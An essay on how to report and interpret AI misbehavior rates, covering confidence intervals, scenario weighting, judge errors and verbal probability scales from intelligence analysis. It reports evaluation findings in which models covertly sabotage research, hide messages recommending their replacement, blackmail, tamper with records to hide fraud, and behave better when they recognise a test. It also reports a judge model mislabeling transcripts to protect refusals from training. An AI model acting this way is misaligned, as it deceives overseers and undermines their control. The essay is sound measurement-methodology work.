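In a 1998 experiment, Hsee asked some participants to imagine receiving a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50. Others imagined receiving a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. The scarf group rated the giver as more generous, at 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 5.00 for the coat group. Both groups knew the price of their gift but judged it against other items in the shop.

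This result has replicated much better than the one about the kiss. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,646 people and adjusted the prices for inflation. Participants rated the scarf's giver 5.50 and the coat's giver 4.61, a slightly larger effect than Hsee had found.

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, applied the idea to risk by giving people information about the likelihood of serious accidents at a chemical plant. In one experiment, as Sunstein reports, each participant saw a single probability, and the average amount they would pay for insurance did not differ between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell such probabilities apart, including comparisons with risks they already have some feeling for, such as dying in a car accident.

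All of these probabilities are much smaller than most published misbehavior rates. Readers can compare 50 percent to a coin toss, so they probably recognize it as high even when they see it alone. Low rates are more likely to be hard to judge on their own. A reader who saw only GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent in Gray Swan's cheating test, or only Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1 percent, might well think "small" either way and miss a fivefold difference.

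Comparing risks side by side does not make people respond in proportion to their size, however. Sunstein describes a study of road injuries in which participants considered two risk reductions together. They would pay only about 20 percent more for a reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000, although the first was three times as large.

A side-by-side comparison could make a trivial difference look important. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who see two options together overestimate how much the difference will matter to them later, a tendency they called distinction bias. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021) repeated two of their experiments and found mixed support, so distinction bias is a weak reason to leave comparisons out.

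Evaluability predicts that readers would understand a rate only if the report put at least one other rate next to it. Useful comparisons include the previous model on the same test, other developers' models, and the same model without the test's pressure. Readers who saw only Model A's 1 percent would have to guess whether that was good. Adding that Model B hid the message in 50 percent of runs would show them that a much higher rate was possible.

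Fuzzy-trace theory instead suggests that a well-chosen phrase such as "almost always passed the message on" could work even without a second model. Researchers could compare the two predictions by giving some readers the phrase, some the second model's rate and some both, then asking them all how much they would trust Model A with their email.

Developers would need to choose the comparison as carefully as they report the number. In Hsee's experiment, the cheaper gift seemed more generous because it was near the top of the price range for its kind of item. Similarly, a model that misbehaves in 10 percent of runs could look safer in a table of models at 40 to 60 percent than a model at 5 percent in a table of models at 1 percent. A developer could exploit this by listing only worse models. Readers would be harder to mislead if every developer reported results from the same test for the same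 set of models.

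## What a percentage from an evaluation does and does not say

Comparing two rates helps readers only if both measure what they appear to measure. Model A's 1 percent comes from 100 runs of one scenario, scored by one judge. With fewer runs, different scenarios or a less careful judge, the same model's rate could have been 0 or 5 percent.

### How many runs

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) shows how much depends on the number of runs. The study placed 12 models in a simulated AI company and assigned each one research it objected to. Each model had 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 judged the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20. The other ten models did so in none of their 200 combined runs.

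As percentages, these results are 55, 5 and 0. To show how far chance could have moved them, Lynch and colleagues used Wilson intervals, a type of confidence interval that works well for small samples and for rates near zero. If a model misbehaves in k of n runs, the two ends of the interval are:

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96, so z² is about 3.84. With 20 runs, the bottom of the fraction is therefore 23.84. Three results show how the formula works:

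- For 0 of 20, the top is 1.92 ± 1.92, or 0 and 3.84. Dividing by 23.84 gives 0 and 16 percent.
- For 1 of 20, the top is 2.92 ± 2.71, or 0.21 and 5.63, which gives about 1 and 24 percent.
- For 10 of 20, the top is 11.92 ± 4.79, or 7.14 and 16.71, which gives about 30 and 70 percent.

With 100 runs each, Model A's interval is 0.2 to 5.4 percent and Model B's is 40 to 60 percent.

Twenty runs are therefore plenty to tell a rate near zero from a rate near 50 percent, but far too few to tell 0 from 5 percent. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model but cannot support a ranking of models by rate. For example, Kimi K2.6 had a single case. By a standard method that builds on Wilson's, its underlying rate could be anywhere from 12 percentage points below to 24 points above that of a model with no cases in 20 runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges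 and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends giving an interval for the difference between two models, as in this example, instead of a separate interval for each. The comparison is also more precise if both models faced the same test items, because some of the noise is shared and cancels out.

The simplest formula for error bars fails badly on small samples. For 0 of 20, it gives an interval of 0 to 0 percent, which wrongly implies that 20 clean runs prove the rate is zero. For 1 of 20, it gives −5 to 15 percent, although a rate can't be negative. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

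Pooling can make a result look more certain than it is. The Wilson interval for 0 of 200 ends at 1.9 percent, but that limit applies to the average rate across the ten models. Each model had only 20 runs, so any one of them could still have an underlying rate of up to 16 percent.

A count also needs a definition of what was counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the ten models with no covert sabotage, but in 11 of its 20 runs it interfered with the work without permission and told the team what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. A summary that called both "unauthorized action" would report the same 55 percent for two models that behaved quite differently.

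### Which situations

More runs narrow the interval but cannot show which situations the rate covers. The April 2026 propensity study by Järviniemi and colleagues includes a table of every model's results in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 532 of 8,307 runs, or 6.4 percent. All 532 cases came from two of the 11 scenarios, where its rates were 6 percent (188 of 3,093) and 14 percent (344 of 2,420).

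Two thirds of the model's runs came from those two scenarios, because the researchers ran more trials where they expected to learn more. That was sensible, but it raised the pooled rate. If each scenario counts equally, Claude Opus 4.5's rate is the average of 6 percent, 14 percent and nine zeros, or about 1.8 percent.

The choice of weights can even change which model looks better. GPT-5.2 misbehaved in 899 of 22,941 runs:

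| How the runs count | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every run equally | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Every scenario equally | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Less weight for variants of the same scenario | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The last row uses the weights that Järviniemi and colleagues chose for their analysis because several of their scenarios are similar. The unequal sampling does not undermine their main results, since they did not set out to rank models, but it would mislead a reader who compared the table's totals.

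The Wilson interval for 532 of 8,307 is 5.9 to 7.0 percent. It excludes 1.8 percent because it accounts only for chance variation within the same mix of scenarios.

None of the three rows gives the correct rate, because none matches what a particular user will ask of the model. A company that wanted an assistant to pick out important messages would learn most from the scenario that resembles the one with Models A and B. In that scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 suppressed the message in none of 326 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 267 of 1,086. A company that wanted an assistant to draft and send emails should look at the 14 percent and at the behavior behind it. In that scenario, the model failed to send an email its user had requested, opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Järviniemi and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that the newest Claude models often asked the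 user for clarification instead, for reasons that were not obviously misaligned. Nearly two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's recorded misbehavior came from this scenario.

Even a rate for one scenario is an average over conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the details at random but favored those they thought would provoke misbehavior. For example, in scenarios that could include a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people it worked for, about three quarters of the runs included one.

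In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Rates also vary over time in real use. Williams and colleagues found that in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic, the rate of a type of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

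### The search for bad cases

Testers who want to study misbehavior have to find some first, and the search can raise the rate they report. Suppose a team writes 50 versions of a scenario and runs each 20 times, and the model's underlying rate is 5 percent in all of them. There is about a 98 percent chance that at least one version will show misbehavior in 3 or more of its 20 runs, a rate of at least 15 percent. If that happens and the team publishes only the version with the highest rate, readers will see at least three times the true rate.

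Rerunning the chosen version would remove that kind of luck, but the scenario would still not be typical, because some versions really do provoke more misbehavior than others and the search selects those.

The search can also distort comparisons through what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose a team threatens a model with replacement and adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. The team then removes the threat, sees less misbehavior, and concludes that the model was protecting itself. But the team had tuned everything else with the threat present, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and conditions.

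Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low rate might therefore mean only that nobody had looked for a version in which that model would commit sabotage. Revising a scenario can also lower a model's rate. In a different scenario, about leaking confidential information, Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 20 runs of the final version, but earlier drafts had produced higher rates.

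A developer could tell readers how many versions it tried, which models it tried them on, and whether the published rate comes from fresh runs. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a rate is high or low because of how long the developer searched.

### Mistaken judges

Testers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. If t is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the judge catches, and c the share of clean runs that it correctly clears, the measured rate is:

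m = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

t = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to apply this correction to model judges. Testers have people label a sample of runs, use those labels to estimate s and c, and then correct the rate for the remaining runs.

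The correction works much better for high rates than for low ones. The judge from the first section caught 85 percent of real cases and cleared 99 percent of clean runs. With those figures, the formula turns the measured rates of 1.84 and 43 percent back into the true rates of 1 percent for Model A and 50 percent for Model B. If the testers had underestimated c by one percentage point, believing that the judge cleared only 98 percent of clean runs, the formula would still give 49 percent for Model B but slightly less than zero for Model A.

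*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that missed cases reduce every rate by the same proportion, while the effect of false alarms grows as the true rate shrinks. Testers who report a rate near 1 percent would therefore need people to check many clean runs, or at least every run that the judge flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate that accounts for the judge's mistakes, which the usual interval leaves out.

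A measured rate of zero can be just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge that recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of problems that occurred in an automated customer service system. The paper concludes that a 0 percent rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the conversations.

These corrections assume that a judge's error rate is constant, which may not be true. Lynch and colleagues gave model judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied, so the right answer was always no. When the prompt stated that "no" labels would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74 percent of its attempts. When the prompt stated that "yes" labels would be used this way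 instead, it answered wrongly in 3 percent. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11 percent of attempts in the first condition, but the researchers had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so this does not show that GPT-5.5 is a more reliable judge in general. The experiment suggests that testers should measure a judge's error rate with the same prompt and the same kind of transcript as in the actual test.

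### Models that recognize the test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the original version of the 2025 blackmail test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented awareness of being tested, its blackmail rate rose to about 7 percent. Suppressing this activity could have other effects too, but the result is a reason to be careful with a rate of zero from a model that can recognize tests.

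Recognizing a test might also raise a model's rate of misbehavior, if the model treats the scenario as a story and plays the part it thinks the story calls for. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more often than any other model. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction. Testers can report how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

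Models are less likely to classify an evaluation as a test when it replays real conversations, as OpenAI does to forecast deployment rates. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

### From one run to many uses

Suppose none of these problems applies, and Model A really hides 1 percent of the messages that recommend replacing it. Whether that is a lot depends on how many such messages it will handle.

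If p is the probability of misbehavior in one use, the probability of no misbehavior is 1 − p. For two independent uses, it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n uses it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one case is everything that remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 100 messages, the chance that Model A hides none is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so the chance that it hides at least one is about 63 percent. On average, it will hide 100 × 0.01 = 1 message.

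| Messages | Model A: chance of at least one hidden | Model A: average number hidden | Model B: chance of at least one hidden | Model B: average number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | over 99.9% | 50 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | over 99.9% | 500 |

By 1,000 messages, both models are almost certain to have hidden something. The formula therefore gives nearly the same result for both, even though Model B has hidden 50 times as many messages. Anyone who uses the formula to show that a small rate matters should also give the average number of hidden messages.

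The average number of harmful answers per day is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer to each, and they treat the probability of at least one harmful answer per day as about 1. The average number is 1, but the probability is 63 percent, because some days would have two or more harmful answers and others none.

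Their experiments show how much a percentage can depend on the number of answers collected for each request. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Both percentages are correct, but neither is the share of all answers that were harmful.

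The difference between two tiny failure rates can also matter at scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can look nearly perfect on a benchmark and still differ greatly in how often they fail. A model that works 99.9 percent of the time fails 1,000 times in a million uses, while one that works 99.999 percent of the time fails 10 times, though most readers would probably think of both as almost always working.

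The formula is valid only if n counts situations like those in the test. If 1 in 10,000 of a company's emails recommends replacing the assistant, a million emails include about 100 that do, and Model A would hide about one email, not 10,000.

The 63 percent figure also holds only if the uses are independent. Suppose instead that Model A's 1 percent comes entirely from 1 in 100 customers, whose settings make it hide every such message. A customer with 100 messages would then have a 1 percent chance of losing all of them and a 99 percent chance of losing none. All of Claude Opus 4.5's cases occurred in two of 11 scenarios, which suggests that such clustering is realistic.

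### When a yes-or-no reading is right

Reading a rate as a simple yes is sometimes correct, most clearly when the result is the first proof that a behavior occurs. If people doubted that any model would covertly sabotage its developer's research, one confirmed run would be enough to show that one does, whether the rate was 5 or 55 percent. A person should read the transcript to confirm the run, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs has an 18 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 20 clean runs.

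Very heavy use can also justify a plain yes to the question of whether a model misbehaves. A developer whose model will meet the relevant situation millions of times should plan for the misbehavior to happen, whether the rate is 1 percent or 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even behavior nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. But the difference between 1 percent and 50 percent still matters a lot to a customer who sends only ten messages.

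People argue most about irreversible harm. A company can track how often ordinary mistakes happen and improve the model. If the first case would be a catastrophe, learning from it would come too late, and an average over many uses is little reassurance. It is then reasonable to ask whether the model could cause such harm at all, and to add safeguards if it could.

However, a test cannot show that a model will never misbehave. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that there are so many possible inputs that a search may never find every one that leads to catastrophic behavior. If any probability above zero disqualified a model, no test could clear one, and the rule would not help anyone choose between two models.

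Setting a limit in advance gives a yes-or-no answer that still takes the size of the rate into account. Suppose a company expects 10,000 messages like the one in the test each year and will accept at most a 10 percent chance that the assistant hides even one. By the formula above, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 95,000. A model passes only if its whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Models A and B would fail, and so would Model C, despite its result of 0 in 100 runs, because its interval reaches 3.7 percent.

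Reporting only whether a model ever misbehaved is misleading when a decision depends on how often it did. Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would tamper with company records to help a user cover up fraud, and 11 of 13 models did so at least once. Those 11 include both Claude Opus 4.8, which did it in 1 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4, which did it in all 20. Someone choosing between the two would need the rates, as would someone comparing models on the 2025 blackmail test, where rates ranged from zero to 96 percent.

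A yes-or-no reading also hides changes over time, such as a developer reducing a model's misbehavior rate from 50 to 1 percent. Developers who expected the public to read their results this way would have less reason to reduce a rate they couldn't bring to zero, and less reason to publish it.

### Estimating very rare behavior

To show by direct counting that a rate is below 1 in 95,000, the company in the example would need about 365,000 runs without a case. Even after 2,000 runs without a case, the Wilson interval still extends to about 1 in 500. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the phrase "zero is not a rate" to describe this problem.

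Several methods from 2026 get around this by making the behavior more common, measuring how often it occurs, and then calculating the original model's rate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

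Reichherzer and colleagues start from a model that a developer has trained further to avoid some failure. Their example is a small model that learned to compare secret codes without giving anything away to an attacker. They look at how the extra training changed the probability of each next word, then reverse that change and continue past the point of undoing it until the failure is common. One batch of 1,024 runs produced 124 failures. From these failures, they calculate how quickly the rate falls as the model moves back toward its trained version, and extend that trend to the version people would use.

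Of 41 estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. With about 1,000 labeled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. Even with a margin as wide as a factor of three, an estimate can distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000, which a result of "no failures" in 1,000 runs cannot do.

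The main weakness is that the amplified failures may not resemble the ordinary ones. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives the example of a model that rarely insults people. If the altered model only ever uses one particular insult, the trend will reflect only that insult, and the estimate will be too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows a similar problem with forecasts that extrapolate from the worst results in a test set. They normally err on the high side, but they can be too low when the test set happens to miss a rare type of input on which the model often fails.

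The method of Reichherzer and colleagues also requires the probabilities of every possible next word, before and after the extra training, which outsiders cannot get for most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers. It was used to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long responses. The method generates prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe and moves step by step toward those that draw increasingly long answers, tracking how rare each step is. The estimates varied substantially with the recipe. The paper describes the results as reference measures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

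## Verbal probability scales in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have worked on a similar reporting problem since the 1950s. They usually can't count cases as AI testers do, because a particular invasion or coup happens at most once. Instead, they judge how probable the event is and report that with a word such as "unlikely". Agencies use verbal probability scales, which are fixed lists of words that each stand for a range of probabilities, so that readers understand the word as the analyst meant it.

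### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent had helped to write it at the CIA. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that a few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had read the phrase as meaning something much less likely.

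Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant by the wording they had agreed on. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. This worried him more than the State Department's misreading, because the board had already issued more than two dozen estimates and might have been agreeing on words while meaning different odds. AI testers who all approve the word "sometimes" could likewise have different rates in mind.

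Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to fix the problem with a chart. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and kept only five phrases between certainty and impossibility:

| Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 100% | Certainty |
| 93%, give or take about 6 points | Almost certain |
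| 75%, give or take about 12 points | Probable |
| 50%, give or take about 10 points | Chances about even |
| 30%, give or take about 10 points | Probably not |
| 7%, give or take about 5 points | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | Impossibility |

Kent left "possible" out of the five phrases. He wanted analysts to save it for important events that they could neither rule out nor give odds for, and never to add a word such as "serious" or "distinct". In his example, any of the ten horses in a race could possibly win, even the one with three legs, but the odds against that one are overwhelming. The result of a capability evaluation is similar, because it shows that a model can do something but not how likely the model is to do it.

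Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, resisted the chart. By his account, they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of such uncertain matters. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well" because these suggest odds without stating any, and one of them accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent thought the poets' phrases let writers avoid committing themselves. But he granted the poets one strong point, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

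Kent gave up on getting everyone to accept a single vocabulary. When the CIA later republished his essay, its editors noted that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

Vague wording continued to cause trouble. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how President Kennedy asked the US military chiefs in 1961 to evaluate the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30 percent, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable.

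### The current US and UK scales

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). British agencies use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out for the public.

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
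|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
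| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The US ranges meet at their edges, while the UK ranges have gaps between them. Defence Intelligence (2023), the British military agency that developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s, says the gaps are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy. As a result, the UK scale has no term for exactly 50 percent.

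The two scales also give different words to the same judgment. An American analyst who put the probability of a coup at 42 percent would call it "unlikely", and a British analyst with the same view would call it a "realistic possibility". NATO has a third scale, with only five terms, on which 42 percent is an "even chance".

### Likelihood and confidence

Both countries also require analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. Friedman and colleagues use a coin as an example. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone predicting the winner of a match between two unfamiliar teams might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence.

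In the United States, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive's stated reason is to avoid confusion. A sentence such as "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the evidence for a probable attack is thin, or that an attack is improbable. Separate sentences remove the ambiguity: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single source."

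Analysts also have to explain their confidence. The National Intelligence University traces this requirement partly to the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which used confidence language without explaining it and turned out to be badly wrong. Congress responded in 2004 with a law under which reviewers check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty or confidence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

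The rules have not ended the confusion. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included the official list of likelihood terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia's president had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers had to guess whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or only less well supported.

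The same distinction applies to misbehavior rates. Suppose a third party tests Model A in 10,000 runs across 50 email scenarios and gets 1 percent, the same rate as in the original 100 runs of one scenario. The new result is much better evidence. A developer with only the original test could write: "Model A hid the message in 1 of 100 runs. We have low confidence that it would do so as rarely in other situations, because we tested only one." If the developer wrote instead that it had "low confidence that Model A hides messages", readers could think that the model probably doesn't hide messages, when the developer meant that the evidence was weak.

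### How people read the words

An early test of probability phrases used 23 NATO officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general. According to *Perception of Probability Words*, an online account, the officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", in which only the probability phrase changed, and gave each one a percentage. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, later wrote that the officers broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on the other phrases. Wark's CIA survey of people working in intelligence, published as *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* alongside Kent's essay, had similarly found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions.

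Professional analysts still don't read the terms as the official scales define them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts. The analysts rated how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, could replace each of eight phrases. For "remote chance", the best match averaged 23 percent among the Canadians and 17 percent among the British. The Canadians placed "remote chance" slightly above "very unlikely", although the US scale puts it lower.

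These averages are probably higher than a typical analyst's answer. The Canadians' answers for "remote chance" had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, which suggests that a few very high answers pulled the average up. The steps of 10 also left no choice between 0 and 10 percent, so an analyst who thought "remote" meant 3 percent couldn't say so. Still, on average, only 56 percent of the British analysts' readings fell within the official British range then in use, and 53 percent fell within the US range. Ho and colleagues then built a new scale from the Canadian answers, and 79 percent of the British readings matched it. An agency can therefore improve a scale by asking people what the words mean to them before setting the ranges.

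A much larger survey shows how non-specialists read the words. In early 2026, Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, released data from an online quiz in which over 5,000 people assigned percentages to 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the middle answer for each phrase and the range that remains after leaving out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers:

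| Phrase | Middle answer | Range without the extremes | Official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 1–5% (US) |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | Above 0 to about 5% (UK) |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | About 10–20% (UK) |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 20–45% (US), about 25–35% (UK) |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | About 40% to under 50% (UK) |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 55–80% (US), about 55–75% (UK) |
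| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 95–99% (US), about 95% to under 100% (UK) |

Participants disagreed more about "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase, and their median answer was well above the official British range. A typical participant would read the American analyst's "unlikely" as about 20 percent and the British analyst's "realistic possibility" as about 60 percent, even though both analysts put the chance of a coup at 42 percent.

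The low end of the table matters most for misbehavior rates. "Remote chance" and "highly unlikely" are separate categories on the UK scale, but the participants read them almost identically. In percentage points, the measure Thimons uses, people disagreed about "remote chance" no more than about "likely", but in relative terms they disagreed much more. The range for "remote chance" runs from 1 to 20 percent, so one reader may expect 20 times as many cases as another. The range for "likely" runs from 60 to 85 percent, so the highest reading is less than one and a half times the lowest.

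The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and more educated than the public. Thimons suggests that many of them may use probability words at work. A sample of the general public might well disagree more.

### Numbers next to the words

Agencies often print the scale in a separate table, but many readers don't look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, most of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the author had meant.

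One group saw only the probability phrases. A second could click on a link to the US scale, and a third could see the numerical range by hovering over the phrase. A fourth saw a dual format, with the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues measured how much each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. If someone thought it meant 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges shared the 10 points from 5 to 15 and together covered the 19 points from 1 to 20, so the overlap was 10/19, or about 53 percent.

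| Format | Average overlap with the US scale | Best estimates within the US range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47 percent of the people given a link to the definitions clicked on it, and those who did checked the definitions for an average of two of the eight sentences. If an AI developer defines its terms in an appendix, most readers will probably miss the definitions.

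This experiment had no group that saw numbers without words, so it can't show whether the words contributed anything. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added that comparison. Its 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States first saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent and "likely" means 60 to 90 percent, though some saw a version without the numbers. They then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the group, the forecast gave the probability that half of them would survive or that half would die, and expressed it as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the corresponding range, or as both.

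Among people who had seen the full scale, 40 percent of those who then read only a word gave a best estimate within the official range. Among those who read the numerical range, with or without the word, 69 percent did, so adding the word made no measurable difference.

Among people who saw only the words, the median answer was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", so a typical reader in this group barely distinguished between opposite forecasts. Over a third of the group answered between 49 and 51 percent, compared with 9 percent of those who saw both formats and 6 percent of those who saw only numbers. Mandel and Irwin think that many of the people who answered about 50 percent may have meant "I don't know". Some may also have repeated a number from the forecast, which was about *half* of the civilians. When the researchers left out everyone who answered about 50 percent,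 readers of the words did better but still agreed with the scale less than readers of the numbers.

Of the people who had a numerical range on the screen, 31 percent still gave a best estimate outside it. In both experiments, participants who scored better on a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, tended to agree more with the scale.

### What rounding to words costs

Converting probabilities to words would lose information even if every reader had memorized the scale. On the US scale, forecasts of 21 and 44 percent both become "unlikely". This is harmless if forecasters can't tell such probabilities apart. It could even help if they tend to be overconfident, because rounding would move their most extreme forecasts toward the middle.

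Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, who answered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasters gave whole percentages, which allow 101 answers. The researchers grouped these forecasts into coarser categories matching common ways of writing about uncertainty. They used seven categories for scales like the current US one, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

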